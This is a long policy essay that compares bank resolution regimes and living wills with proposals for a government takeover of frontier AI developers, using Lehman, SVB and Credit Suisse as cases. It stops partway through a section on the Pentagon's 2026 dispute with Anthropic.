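# Bank resolution regimes and living wills as templates for planned government takeover of AI developers

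## How bank resolution works

Bank resolution is a legal process in which a public body, called the resolution authority, takes control of a failing bank, keeps its essential services running and imposes losses on its owners and creditors. In the United States, the resolution authority is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures bank deposits. Most large economies wrote or rewrote their resolution laws after the 2008 financial crisis so that officials would not again have to improvise a takeover during a panic. Whether a government could prepare in the same way to take control of a frontier AI developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached) depends on how much of this system would work for a firm that is not a bank.

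### Lehman Brothers, AIG and the standard that followed

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the FDIC could take over an insured bank, but it had no power over the holding company that owned the bank, or over investment banks and insurers. Most of those firms had to go through ordinary bankruptcy if they failed. A bankruptcy court freezes a company's debts while creditors argue over who gets what, which can take years. That may suit a retailer, which can keep selling goods in the meantime. But a financial firm depends on short-term borrowing and the confidence of its trading partners, and it tends to lose both on the day it files.

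Lehman Brothers was an investment bank with $700 billion in assets. According to *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime* (Suska 2017), it had more than 7,000 legal entities and over 900,000 derivatives positions (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). Lehman's officials estimated that an orderly unwinding might take six months, with support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On September 14, 2008 they learned that no support was coming, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early the next morning. Bankruptcy normally brings a stay, which temporarily bars creditors from ending contracts or seizing assets, but the law exempted derivatives, and most of Lehman's counterparties rushed to terminate theirs. The contracts were very hard to value. In one dispute, Lehman claimed $484 million from a counterparty that claimed $217 million from Lehman. Within two days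 of the filing, a $62 billion money market fund that held Lehman's debt announced losses for its investors, and savers pulled more than $300 billion out of similar funds during the rest of that week.

By contrast, the government rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG) one day after Lehman's filing. A cut in AIG's credit rating obliged it to post another $8.6 billion in collateral, which it did not have. The New York Fed and the Treasury arranged an $85 billion loan in exchange for 79.9 percent of the company's equity. AIG stayed open and its trading partners were paid. But the rescue's legal basis was doubtful. Suska notes that the Federal Reserve had no clear authority to take an equity stake in return for a loan, so officials placed the shares in a trust. Within three weeks Congress had authorised up to $700 billion for buying troubled assets. Taxpayers now bore risks that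 private investors had chosen to take, which gave future investors reason to expect similar rescues.

Bankruptcy had spread the damage, and bailouts had spared the people who should have borne it. In October 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, wrote a standard for an alternative to both. G20 leaders endorsed it a month later as "a new international standard for resolution regimes", a phrase the FSB quotes in its foreword. The current edition, *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024), has the same twelve attributes as the original. They cover the scope of the regime, the resolution authority, its powers, the treatment of collateral and client assets, safeguards for creditors, funding, the legal basis for cross-border cooperation, crisis management groups, cooperation agreements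 for individual firms, resolvability, planning, and access to information. A firm is resolvable to the extent that its organisation would let an authority take it over and run it without disorder. A crisis management group is a standing group of home and host authorities that prepares for the resolution of one cross-border bank.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) standard is meant to let authorities resolve a firm without exposing taxpayers to losses from propping it up, while its vital economic functions continue. The FSB added annexes in 2014, including ones on insurers and client assets, and in 2024 revised only the annex on market infrastructure, such as clearing houses. The standard has no legal force until a country writes it into its own law, and it had no real test at a larger scale until the bank failures of 2023, according to the FSB's *2023 resolution report* (2023).

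### The American regimes and their European counterparts

American law puts different parts of a banking group through different procedures. The insured bank, which holds people's deposits, goes to the FDIC under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. The FDIC may act as receiver, winding the bank up or selling it, or as conservator, running the bank with the aim of preserving it. It usually wants to sell the bank to another bank over a weekend. In the speech *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, Hill (2025), then the FDIC's acting chairman, compared a failed bank in public hands to a melting ice cube, because it loses deposits and value while the authority holds it.

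The holding company at the top of the group is an ordinary corporation, and if it fails it normally goes to a bankruptcy court. Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is meant to make such a bankruptcy bearable. Section 165(d) requires the largest groups to file a living will, formally called a resolution plan, that explains how the firm would wind itself down or restructure in an orderly way if it failed. The Federal Reserve, which reviews the plans jointly with the FDIC, requires one from the most complex groups every two years and from the others every three. Each plan has a public and a confidential part. The confidential parts reportedly run to tens of thousands of pages, and JPMorgan Chase claimed that more than a thousand of its employees worked on its plan.

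Regulators can impose stricter requirements on a firm, restrict its growth or make it sell businesses if it does not remove the obstacles to its resolution. In 2014 the regulators rejected the early plans of eleven big banks. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported in May that the two agencies had found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the latest plans of the eight largest American banks. It is hard to know how much that finding shows, since none of the eight has had to carry out its plan.

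Title II of the same act is the fallback. It lets the FDIC take over a failing financial company whose bankruptcy would threaten financial stability. The living will describes a bankruptcy, which the FDIC would not run, so the FDIC has to prepare its own plans for Title II. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) makes a fair case that the banks' work still helps, because a simpler corporate structure and better estimates of where cash and capital sit are useful under either law. The FDIC had never used Title II when it published that paper. Martin Gruenberg, its chairman at the time, said that until the agency had resolved a global American bank "there will be questions as to whether it can be done" (Reg Report, *Report outlines progress agency has made toward using expanded resolution powers*).

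European law has less of this layering. In the European Union, the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014 requires every member state to have a resolution authority with a common set of powers, and the Single Resolution Board in Brussels handles the largest banks of the euro area. In Britain, the Banking Act 2009 gives the task to the central bank, the Bank of England. Parliament passed the act after the government had nationalised the mortgage lender Northern Rock under an emergency statute, and the Treasury still decides whether to take a bank into temporary public ownership. Under both systems, the authority can act on the bank or its parent, and it writes the resolution plan itself. A bank whose failure would do little public harm goes through ordinary insolvency. British law also requires the largest banks to keep household deposits legally and operationally separate from investment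 banking. This separation, called a ring-fence, lets one part of a group survive, or come under public control, without the rest.

### From Friday evening to Monday morning

The FDIC's paper describes a Title II resolution in enough detail to trace one through a weekend. Suppose a group with $1 trillion in assets has lost heavily on its loans. Its parent holding company owns an insured bank, a securities dealer and several foreign subsidiaries.

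Title II has no preset list of covered firms. It can apply to any financial company, other than an insured bank, that meets the conditions when it fails, but the FDIC has prepared mainly for the eight American banking groups that regulators consider globally important. As one of these firms weakens, it passes warning levels that it set under Title I and notifies the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. The FDIC begins to plan for a takeover and talks to its foreign counterparts through the crisis management group, while the firm tries to recover and prepares for bankruptcy in case it cannot.

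The trigger is the legal or factual condition that must be met before the authority may take control. Here the company must be in default or in danger of default, and its bankruptcy must threaten serious harm to financial stability. Two agencies make a recommendation, the Treasury Secretary decides in consultation with the President, and a court has 24 hours to review the decision if the company's board objects.

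The FDIC would like its appointment to come late on a Friday afternoon, just after American markets close, because much has to happen before business resumes on Monday, but it accepts that this may not be possible. FDIC chairman Travis Hill said in a June 2026 speech that small failures usually leave the agency plenty of time to prepare, but larger banks tend to fail with less warning, according to American Banker's *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* (2026).

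Once appointed receiver, the FDIC takes over the powers of the holding company's shareholders, directors and officers. It charters a bridge company, a temporary company it controls, to run the failed firm's business until a sale or restructuring. The FDIC moves nearly all the holding company's assets into the bridge, chiefly its shares in the subsidiaries, and needs no consent from a court, a customer or another regulator to do so. The holding company's own shares and most of its unsecured debt stay in the receivership, where their holders become claimants, so the bridge has the assets without most of the debts. This is the American form of bail-in, which means writing down a failing firm's debts or turning them into shares so that its creditors bear the cost of restoring its capital. Some foreign authorities plan to do this within the existing company, without a bridge.

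In a single-point-of-entry resolution, authorities act only on the group's top company. Because only that company has legally failed, the insured bank, the dealer and the foreign subsidiaries can open on Monday as usual. In a multiple-point-of-entry resolution, authorities act separately on several of the group's companies. This suits a group whose parts already run and fund themselves independently, and the FDIC might also have to use it if the losses were too large for the parent to absorb.

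Over the weekend the FDIC can draw on the group's living will, which identifies key employees and the services the subsidiaries share. It must agree on an orderly liquidation plan with the Treasury before it can use any public money. It installs a new board and chief executive from a roster of vetted candidates. It must remove the directors and officers responsible for the failure, but nearly everyone else stays. The new managers run the daily business, while the FDIC controls strategy, senior appointments and funding. If the insured bank has losses, the bridge company can restore the bank's capital by forgiving the parent's loans to it.

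When Lehman failed, many of its counterparties terminated their contracts. Title II bars counterparties from terminating derivatives and similar contracts because of the takeover for one business day. If the bridge assumes the obligations within that day, they cannot terminate on that ground afterwards either. Because this stay does not apply in bankruptcy, and might not have held for contracts under foreign law, regulators told the largest banks in 2017 to write equivalent terms into their contracts. The banks have put similar language into their agreements with key suppliers.

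By Monday morning the group needs cash as well as capital, because a firm can own more than it owes and still be unable to make that day's payments. The FDIC would look first to ordinary lenders and to reserves the group had set aside, then to the Orderly Liquidation Fund, a credit line from the Treasury. For the $1 trillion group, the initial limit would be 10 percent of its assets, or $100 billion. Borrowing more than that, or for longer than 30 days, requires a repayment plan. The fund lends money but does not absorb losses, so if the failed firm's assets do not cover the debt, other large financial companies have to pay the difference.

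The exit takes much longer than the entry, at least nine months by the FDIC's estimate. The bridge's managers sell or close parts of the business and have the rest valued. The FDIC then expects to give the claimants shares and bonds in a successor company, so that the old firm's creditors become its owners. The law allows the bridge two years, with up to three one-year extensions.

Creditors have no vote in a resolution, but they are guaranteed a minimum recovery. The Key Attributes entitle creditors to compensation if they end up worse off than they would have in a liquidation of the firm under ordinary insolvency law. Title II similarly guarantees each claimant at least what a liquidation under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code would have paid. If bondholders would have recovered 40 cents on the dollar in liquidation, a resolution that pays them 55 is lawful, but one that pays them 30 leaves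 them owed another 10. Shareholders of a bank with nothing left after its debts can be wiped out, because they would have received nothing in liquidation either. The difficulty is in estimating the proceeds of a liquidation that never took place, a job EU law gives to an independent valuer.

### What an AI developer consists of

A bank is largely a set of legal claims, which a legal order can move to another company in an evening. A frontier AI developer's central asset is instead its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and a copy fits on a few ordinary disk drives. The developer also has code that trains the models, serves them to customers and monitors their use, as well as training data and records of what users have typed. The staff know how these parts fit together, and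 much of that knowledge is not written down. The computing power comes from large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, which the developer may own but often rents from a cloud company, sometimes in several countries. Some developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are separate companies, while Google DeepMind is a unit of a much larger group.

Title II does not cover AI developers. The U.S. Code's *Orderly Liquidation Authority* subchapter limits it to a "financial company": a bank holding company, a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision, or a company or subsidiary predominantly engaged in financial activities. A company is not predominantly financial if less than 85 percent of its consolidated revenue comes from financial activities, and a business that sells subscriptions and access to AI models falls far below that threshold. Regulators could not easily avoid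 this limit by placing an AI developer under Federal Reserve supervision, because Title I has its own 85 percent test, based on revenue or assets, in the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* title. Whether the firm is a financial company is one of only two points the court may examine in its 24-hour review. Under current law, an AI developer that ran out of money would go to an ordinary bankruptcy court, and Congress would have to pass a new statute before the FDIC could use its Title II powers on one.

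## What happened when large banks failed

The failures of five large banks have tested resolution regimes since 2017: Banco Popular in Spain, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic in the United States, and Credit Suisse in Switzerland. Four of them had a resolution plan on file. For Banco Popular and Credit Suisse the plan was a bail-in, but a larger competitor acquired each bank instead.

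### Banco Popular, sold overnight

Banco Popular had €147 billion in assets and lent heavily to small and medium-sized Spanish firms. In December 2016 the Single Resolution Board, the EU authority responsible for the bank, adopted a plan for its failure. The Single Resolution Board (2017) had concluded that ordinary insolvency would harm the Spanish economy too much. It preferred a bail-in at the parent company, after which the managers would have a month to submit a reorganisation plan.

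Six months later the bank ran out of cash. It had lost €3.5 billion in 2016, mainly on real estate, and customers had been withdrawing deposits for months. *The resolution of Banco Popular* (Mesnard, Margerit and Magnus, 2017), a briefing for the European Parliament, reconstructs the last days, partly from press reports. On May 31 Reuters reported that the board's chair had warned EU officials that the bank might have to be wound down if it found no buyer. The next day the bank's riskiest bonds were trading at distressed prices. EU law is meant to prevent such leaks. According to one of its recitals, which appears in the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 4 October 2024* (2024), news that an authority is examining a bank can be enough to damage the bank.

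On Friday, June 2, the European Central Bank told the board that Banco Popular might be unable to pay its debts within the following week. The board ordered a sale process on Saturday. Two possible buyers signed confidentiality agreements on Sunday and could read the bank's records on Monday. The bank reportedly asked for €2 billion in emergency central bank loans that day and another €1.6 billion on Tuesday, then ran short of assets to pledge as collateral. At 15.30 on Tuesday it had no cash left. By 21.30 the European Central Bank had declared it failing or likely to fail. Santander, a larger Spanish bank, had made the only binding offer. It learned at 6.00 on Wednesday that the authorities had accepted the offer, and it signed at 7.00.

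Santander bought Banco Popular for €1. An independent valuer had valued the bank at between minus €2 billion and minus €8.2 billion, according to FROB, the Spanish resolution authority. Before the sale, the Single Resolution Board wrote off the bank's shares and its riskiest bonds, and converted a second class of bonds into new shares, which it transferred to Santander. The two classes of bonds totalled about €2 billion. Depositors lost nothing, and the Single Resolution Board announced that it had used no public funds. Santander said it would raise €7 billion from its own investors to absorb the business.

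The board had expected Banco Popular to fail by losing its capital. A bail-in repairs capital but brings in no cash, and the bank had already pledged many of its assets, so the board could not be sure that a bail-in would keep it open. The board sold the bank so quickly largely because the bank had been looking for a buyer since April, and bidders had already had a chance to study its books.

Investors sued to annul the resolution, but the EU's General Court dismissed their actions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The actions seeking annulment of the resolution scheme* (2022). In November 2023, the General Court ruled that shareholders and creditors were not entitled to compensation, as Agence Europe reported. The Court of Justice was still deciding an appeal in October 2024, more than seven years after the overnight sale.

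### Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors, and had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) is the fullest official account of its failure and the others that spring. SVB's assets passed $100 billion in 2021, and it filed its first resolution plan in December 2022 under an FDIC rule for insured banks. That rule is separate from the Title I requirement that holding companies prepare living wills. First Republic filed its third plan around the same time, more than four years after its second. The FDIC was still reviewing both plans when the trouble began. Signature had no plan on file because its first was not due until June 2023.

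On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed to raise capital. The next day its share price fell 60 percent and depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. They had lined up another $100 billion in withdrawals for Friday morning. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC had no time to look for a buyer, so it moved the insured deposits into a new bank. More than 90 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured, and the FDIC told the holders of those deposits that they would get part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest.

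This arrangement lasted two days. Depositors elsewhere began to move their money, and on Sunday New York's regulator closed Signature, which had $110 billion in assets. The FDIC must normally choose the resolution that costs its insurance fund least. The Treasury Secretary can lift that rule under a "systemic risk exception" if the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards recommend it, and after consulting the President. She lifted it for both banks that Sunday. This allowed the FDIC to protect all their depositors, and it set up two bridge banks to keep the failed banks' operations running. The Federal Reserve offered every eligible bank loans of up to a year, and it valued the bonds pledged as collateral at face value even if their market price had fallen.

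The FDIC sold nearly all of Signature's deposits and some of its loans within a week. Within two weeks, it sold SVB's deposits and loans to First Citizens, a North Carolina bank. Shareholders lost their investment, and the directors and most senior executives lost their jobs. SVB's failure cost the insurance fund about $20 billion, according to early estimates. The FDIC attributed $15.8 billion of its costs at the two banks to protecting uninsured deposits, which it recovers from other banks through a special levy.

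Running the bridge banks was harder than creating them. Some counterparties at first refused to deal with them, so the FDIC had to call firms individually and publish a letter explaining that the old contracts still bound both sides. The new chief executives had to act at once to keep key staff. Even so, both banks lost deposits and value under government control, which led Hill to compare a failed bank to a melting ice cube. The FDIC also had to borrow from the Federal Reserve at a penalty rate, and took nearly nine months to repay the full amount.

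First Republic, with about $230 billion in assets, survived another seven weeks. California closed it on May 1, and its branches opened that morning as branches of JPMorgan Chase. The FDIC needed neither a bridge bank nor the systemic risk exception, though it expected to lose $13 billion. The longer decline probably helped, since it gave the FDIC time to find a buyer before the bank closed.

SVB's British subsidiary depended on its American parent for technology and could not survive alone when the parent failed. The Bank of England had planned to put the subsidiary through an insolvency procedure, because it was small and provided no critical services. But many British technology firms kept their money there, and buyers came forward when the Bank announced the insolvency on Friday. The Bank prepared for both an insolvency and a sale over the weekend, and on Monday it sold the subsidiary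 to HSBC for £1.

### Credit Suisse and the plan that was ready

Credit Suisse was a much larger and more international bank, and the authorities had far longer to prepare. In October 2022 its customers and trading partners withdrew up to CHF 15 billion a day. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had begun holding intensive meetings of the bank's crisis management group that summer. It had the bank valued twice for a bail-in and shared translated drafts of its resolution order with foreign authorities. FINMA at first needed seven to ten days' notice to carry out a resolution but eventually cut this to five.

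A second run on Credit Suisse began on Wednesday, March 15, 2023, five days after SVB closed. By Saturday the foreign authorities had near-final documents for a single-point-of-entry resolution. The plan would have wiped out the shareholders, converted more than CHF 50 billion of debt into shares and installed new managers. The bank would have reopened on Monday with core capital of about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a very high figure, and a CHF 100 billion credit line from the central bank. The Financial Stability Board found no remaining material obstacle, although the conversion of bonds held by Americans raised questions under US securities law.

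On Sunday the government announced a merger with UBS, the other large Swiss bank. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion, while FINMA ordered CHF 16 billion of the bank's bonds written off, even though shareholders are normally wiped out before bondholders take losses. The government promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion, and the central bank offered two credit facilities of up to CHF 100 billion each. An emergency decree denied both banks' shareholders a vote on the deal. FINMA's resolution powers would not have been enough, since they do not extend to the shareholders of a healthy buyer.

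Swiss officials feared that a bail-in so soon after the American failures would spread losses and panic to other banks. They also doubted that customers would trust Credit Suisse on its own, however much capital it had. The merger offered certainty by Monday morning. It is hard to say whether the officials were right. Thirteen large investors interviewed that July said the market had generally expected a resolution and that they saw the failure as particular to Credit Suisse. Most of the people a Swiss expert group interviewed also thought the risk of a wider crisis was much smaller than the authorities believed.

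Credit Suisse had repaid the government-backed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August, which ended the taxpayers' exposure. But the merger left Switzerland with one very large bank, whose balance sheet was about twice the country's annual economic output. The Financial Stability Board acknowledged that repeated sales to strong competitors could make the too-big-to-fail problem worse. Selling a failing frontier AI developer to a competitor would concentrate the AI industry even faster, because only a handful of companies could plausibly take one over.

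### Why officials set the plans aside

In *Too Scared to Use*, an Iowa Law Review article, Zhang (2026) argues that this record shows a basic flaw in the American regime. Banks and agencies had spent more than a decade preparing living wills and Title II, but regulators used neither in March 2023. Officials have never used Title II, and Zhang expects them to avoid it in the next panic too.

Zhang argues, partly on economic grounds, that living wills and Title II suit a failure whose causes are peculiar to one firm, because they deal with one firm at a time. When people doubt the whole banking system, rescuing or closing one bank does not reassure the customers of the others. Zhang cites three crises. In 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank and had regulators decide which could reopen, and Congress created deposit insurance for all of them. In 2008 the Federal Reserve calmed markets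 with market-wide lending programmes after more limited measures had failed. In 2023 it again lent to the banking system at large. Experience before the FDIC existed also counts against the bankruptcies that living wills describe. Unwinding a failed bank took about six years and depositors recovered only part of their money, so people who knew this withdrew their money at the first sign of trouble.

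SVB looked like a special case because so many of its deposits were uninsured and so much of its money was in bonds that were losing value. But rising interest rates had hurt every bank's bonds, and nobody could tell over one weekend whether the problem would stop at SVB. Wealthy investors were publicly demanding a rescue. An official who tried an untested procedure and failed might cause a recession, while a guarantee had worked before. Zhang thinks almost anyone under this pressure would choose the guarantee.

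This explains the choices of 2023 well, but the claim that regulators abandoned their plans is too strong. Title II excludes insured banks, so it could have been used on SVB's parent company but not on the bank where the run took place. SVB's plan listed a sale of the whole bank by the FDIC among its options, and the FDIC did sell most of the business two weeks after the bank failed. Officials abandoned the principle that uninsured depositors should bear losses, but they took control of all three American banks without much difficulty. This distinction matters for AI developers because a government worried about a dangerous system would care more about control than about who pays.

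Zhang's examples of successful intervention in a single firm are also weaker evidence than they seem, because neither shows that a government can impose losses on a large firm's creditors in the middle of a panic. The FDIC protected every depositor and creditor when it rescued the Chicago bank Continental Illinois in 1984, and private firms put up the money for the 1998 rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management.

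The Financial Stability Board reached a much more favourable verdict. It judged the international framework sound because years of work had given Swiss officials an alternative they could have carried out if the merger talks had failed, and FINMA said it would have done so. Zhang draws the opposite conclusion from the same readiness, because officials had a finished plan and still preferred a rescue. The board was likely to be sympathetic, since it wrote the standard it was judging and consulted the authorities involved. Its evidence supports the narrower conclusion that authorities can prepare the resolution of a global bank in detail, but it remains unknown whether customers would have come back on Monday if the plan had been used.

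### What the preparation was worth

Much of the preparation proved useful even where officials departed from the plan. Credit Suisse could produce new accounts within five days, mid-month, because FINMA had required it to build that capability. It had also simplified its corporate structure and issued enough long-term debt to pay for a recapitalisation. The Swiss government had already drafted a law on public credit for banks in resolution, which it could enact by emergency decree to support the merger instead of a resolution. In the United States, FDIC staff had rehearsed creating bridge banks. They also reached foreign regulators through contacts from the crisis management groups of bigger banks, although none of the three failed banks had such a group. The Bank of England dealt with SVB's subsidiary in less than 72 hours, with little planning specific to that bank, because it had standard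 documents for every type of resolution.

The American banks were short of these capabilities. SVB did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022, and when it needed the money, it had neither the right collateral nor the operational arrangements in place. The banks could not quickly assemble the information a buyer would want or carry out plans to keep key staff. They also lacked the long-term debt that regulators require the largest banks to issue to absorb losses before depositors do. The Financial Stability Board argued that such debt could have prevented the runs or made them much smaller. This is plausible, though Credit Suisse had plenty of it and still suffered a run.

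More paperwork would not have given the FDIC much time with SVB. In 1984 Continental Illinois took ten days to lose about 30 percent of its funding. SVB's British subsidiary lost the same share of its deposits in five or six hours, as customers with banking apps read the news on social media. Even after months of work on a single bank, FINMA needed five days' notice. That would have been too long for SVB, which closed two days after its announcement. Hill has responded by concentrating on what the FDIC needs for a quick sale, such as an online data room that a bank can open to bidders at short notice. The FDIC has also replaced the software it uses to compare bids, a task that often took staff days in 2023 and now takes hours.

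The scope of the regime also mattered, because regulators had concentrated on the biggest global banks and none of the three American banks that failed was among them. The Financial Stability Board has since stressed that any financial institution whose failure could be systemic should come under a resolution regime, according to Finadium's *FSB flags resolution and LAC rules for "banks systemic in failure"*.

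It is less clear that planning makes banks safer before they fail. Supporters hope that writing a living will pushes managers to simplify the firm and take fewer risks, and some large banks have reportedly streamlined their operations as a result. Zhang cites a 2016 government audit that found banks spent between 55,000 and about a million hours a year on their plans, at an annual cost of $500,000 to $105 million. But Zhang expects this burden to shrink once banks only have to update an old plan, which would also weaken their incentive to change. Creditors who expect a rescue will also lend to large banks at lower rates than the risk justifies, regardless of the plans, and the guarantees of 2023 gave them more reason to expect one.

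Zhang suggests that Congress lower the regime's threshold from $250 billion in assets to perhaps $25 billion, so that officials could practise on failures that matter but would not bring down the economy. Experience helped the Federal Reserve, which took nine months to set up six emergency lending programmes during the 2008 crisis but two months to set up thirteen in 2020, when it had the earlier ones to copy. The FDIC has also had practice, having handled more than 3,500 bank failures since 1933, most of them small. An authority for frontier AI developers would have no such history, and with so few firms to oversee, it might face its first real case without having handled a smaller one.

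## What has been proposed and tried for AI developers

*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, by the think tank New Consensus, is the fullest design for a law that would let an American agency take over an AI developer. It sets out what to do if the boom in AI investment ends in a crash. In 2026 the US government intervened three times against Anthropic and OpenAI, relying on laws written for other purposes or on no law at all. None of these interventions was due to either company's finances.

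### A resolution law for technology companies

New Consensus expects a crash to spread from AI companies to the banks and private funds that lend to them, and the US government to respond with another bailout. It also thinks bankruptcy is the wrong procedure for an AI developer. A trustee who liquidates a company sells its assets to the highest bidder. The model weights might go to a foreign government or a dominant competitor, and the records of what users typed might go to data brokers. Hospitals, banks and power companies that relied on the developer's models would lose them overnight.

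Under the proposed act, a Technology Stability Oversight Council would designate in advance the companies the regime covers, called Systemically Important Technology Institutions. Its members would be the heads of the Treasury, three existing regulators of trade, communications and cybersecurity, and the new resolution authority. The council would consider how much essential services depend on a company, how easily its customers could switch, how closely it is tied to the financial system, and how big it is. The act also covers banks, and New Consensus sets numerical thresholds for them but not for technology companies. All four criteria concern a company's importance to others, so a developer with few customers and a very dangerous model might not qualify.

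The resolution authority would be a Federal Digital Infrastructure Corporation, or FDIC-Tech, either a new agency or an independent division of the FDIC. Under powers modeled on Title II, it could seize a designated company, remove its managers and run the business through a bridge company. It would put continuity of service ahead of repaying creditors.

Designated companies would prepare conversion plans instead of living wills, because New Consensus believes that nobody should wind down services this important. New Consensus says little about what a plan should contain, but it would separately require companies to keep detailed technical documentation, place their code in escrow with a third party, and maintain procedures for keeping important services running. These requirements would help in any takeover.

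The trigger for a takeover is insolvency. A company would enter conservatorship once it was "failing or likely to fail", the test that the European Central Bank applied to Banco Popular. New Consensus does not say who would make this finding or whether a court could review it. The act would not let the government take over a profitable developer because its models were dangerous, even if it lost control of one or released one that helped criminals attack a power grid.

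FDIC-Tech could also issue preservation orders, which would forbid a failing company from deleting its code, data or model weights. An order would override contracts that required deletion and any "kill switch" the company had built. This makes sense for an insolvent company, because the weights may be its most valuable asset. But if the model caused the emergency, deletion might be the safest option, and a preservation order could make matters worse by blocking it.

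The government would assume the company's senior debt and take all of its equity. Shareholders would get nothing, and executives would have to return bonuses from the previous five years. If the government had to pay for the company, a formula would set the price. It would add physical assets at their current liquidation value to intellectual property that has already earned revenue, then subtract liabilities. It would exclude goodwill and expected profits.

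Suppose a failed developer owns chips and data centres that would sell for $30 billion and proven software worth $10 billion, and owes $60 billion. The price is zero. The price would still be zero if the company had just trained a model that a competitor would buy for $40 billion, even though an auction would then have left $20 billion for the shareholders. New Consensus assumes that a failed company's equity is worthless, but that would not be true here, and the shareholders would have good reason to sue. Lenders might do better than the act's name suggests, because a government that assumes the senior debt may end up paying it in full.

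The AI industry would cover the costs through a tax on advanced chips and large training runs, and through premiums that designated companies pay into a Digital Stability Fund. The premiums are the only part of the financial design that takes danger into account, and they would be highest for the companies with the most debt, the most dangerous models or the worst safety records. New Consensus estimates that a parallel levy on big banks would raise $15 billion to $20 billion a year, but it gives no rates or revenue for the AI levies, so we can't tell whether the fund could keep a frontier AI developer running.

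New Consensus proposes permanent public control, its biggest departure from bank resolution. It objects to selling failed firms to competitors because such sales make large firms larger, as when JPMorgan Chase bought First Republic. A failed frontier developer would instead become a public research institute modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Scientists, civil society groups, the government and the workforce would have seats on its board. The institute would work on AI safety, build open models for public use and let academic and non-profit researchers use the old company's model weights under safety rules. Failed cloud companies would become public utilities that sell computing power at regulated prices.

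Schneier and Sanders reached a similar conclusion in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* in August 2026. They doubt that either company will make a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train, lose their lead within months and compete with free models that are almost as good. Schneier and Sanders want the government to split each company in two if investors give up on them. The research side would resemble a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and the computing side a local or regional water or electricity utility.

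Like New Consensus, Schneier and Sanders would act only after a financial failure, and they would not give executives or investors a golden parachute. But they would put researchers on civil service pay and let those who object leave, whereas New Consensus would tie pay to private-sector rates, up to a cap. New Consensus's approach to pay is better, at least for the first months, because an AI developer would probably be even harder to run without its key staff than the bridge banks of 2023 were. Schneier and Sanders also don't name an agency, procedure or source of money, so officials would have to improvise the takeover.

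### The case for bankruptcy and the case for markets

Matthew Scherer also expects a crash, but he thinks ordinary bankruptcy can handle it. In the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, he argues that banks need special treatment because a bankruptcy court would freeze other people's money for months or years. AI companies hold no deposits, do not lend to small businesses and do not hold billions of dollars of one another's liquid assets. A developer that runs out of cash can file under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which holds off creditors while the company restructures its debts and stays open. A rescue would also save few jobs, since OpenAI has roughly 4,000 employees, compared with General Motors' 242,000 in 2008. If a crash hurts pensioners, workers or electricity customers, Scherer wants the government to help them directly.

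This only partly addresses the concerns of New Consensus, which mainly fears a Chapter 7 liquidation. Chapter 11 would avoid liquidation, but only if someone lent the company enough to pay for its computing during the reorganization. Scherer also wants regulators to stop the largest technology companies from buying OpenAI or Anthropic cheaply. New Consensus would add an automatic national security review of any sale to keep the assets from foreign adversaries. If both groups of buyers were excluded, few others could afford to run a frontier AI developer, and the only options left might be public ownership and closure.

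Scherer's objection to rewarding reckless investors barely applies to a plan that wipes out shareholders, though it does apply to the lenders whose debt the government would assume. He also doubts that generative AI matters much to national security, because the models make too many mistakes. That view looked weaker after June 2026, when the government held back models from two companies because it thought they were too good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

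In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes any form of public control, including both outright ownership and "soft" nationalisation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies. Thierer argues that an economy discovers which ideas work through competition. If the government owned part of an AI company, he argues, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He also argues that government control over a communications technology would threaten free speech. He would rely on broad taxes and general regulation instead.

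This is a stronger argument against New Consensus's permanent institute than against a temporary takeover that ends in a sale. It also offers little guidance for an emergency in which one company's model is the problem. Thierer's concern about political pressure is harder to dismiss, because the government had already pressured Anthropic without owning any of it.

### The February threat against Anthropic

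Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic until that Friday to drop its restrictions. *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reported that if the company refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare it a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt its model to the military's needs.

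The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, which contains two kinds of power. The government can put its own orders ahead of other customers', which it does regularly. It can also make a company accept a contract, and it can allocate materials, services and facilities, a power it has barely used since the 1950s.

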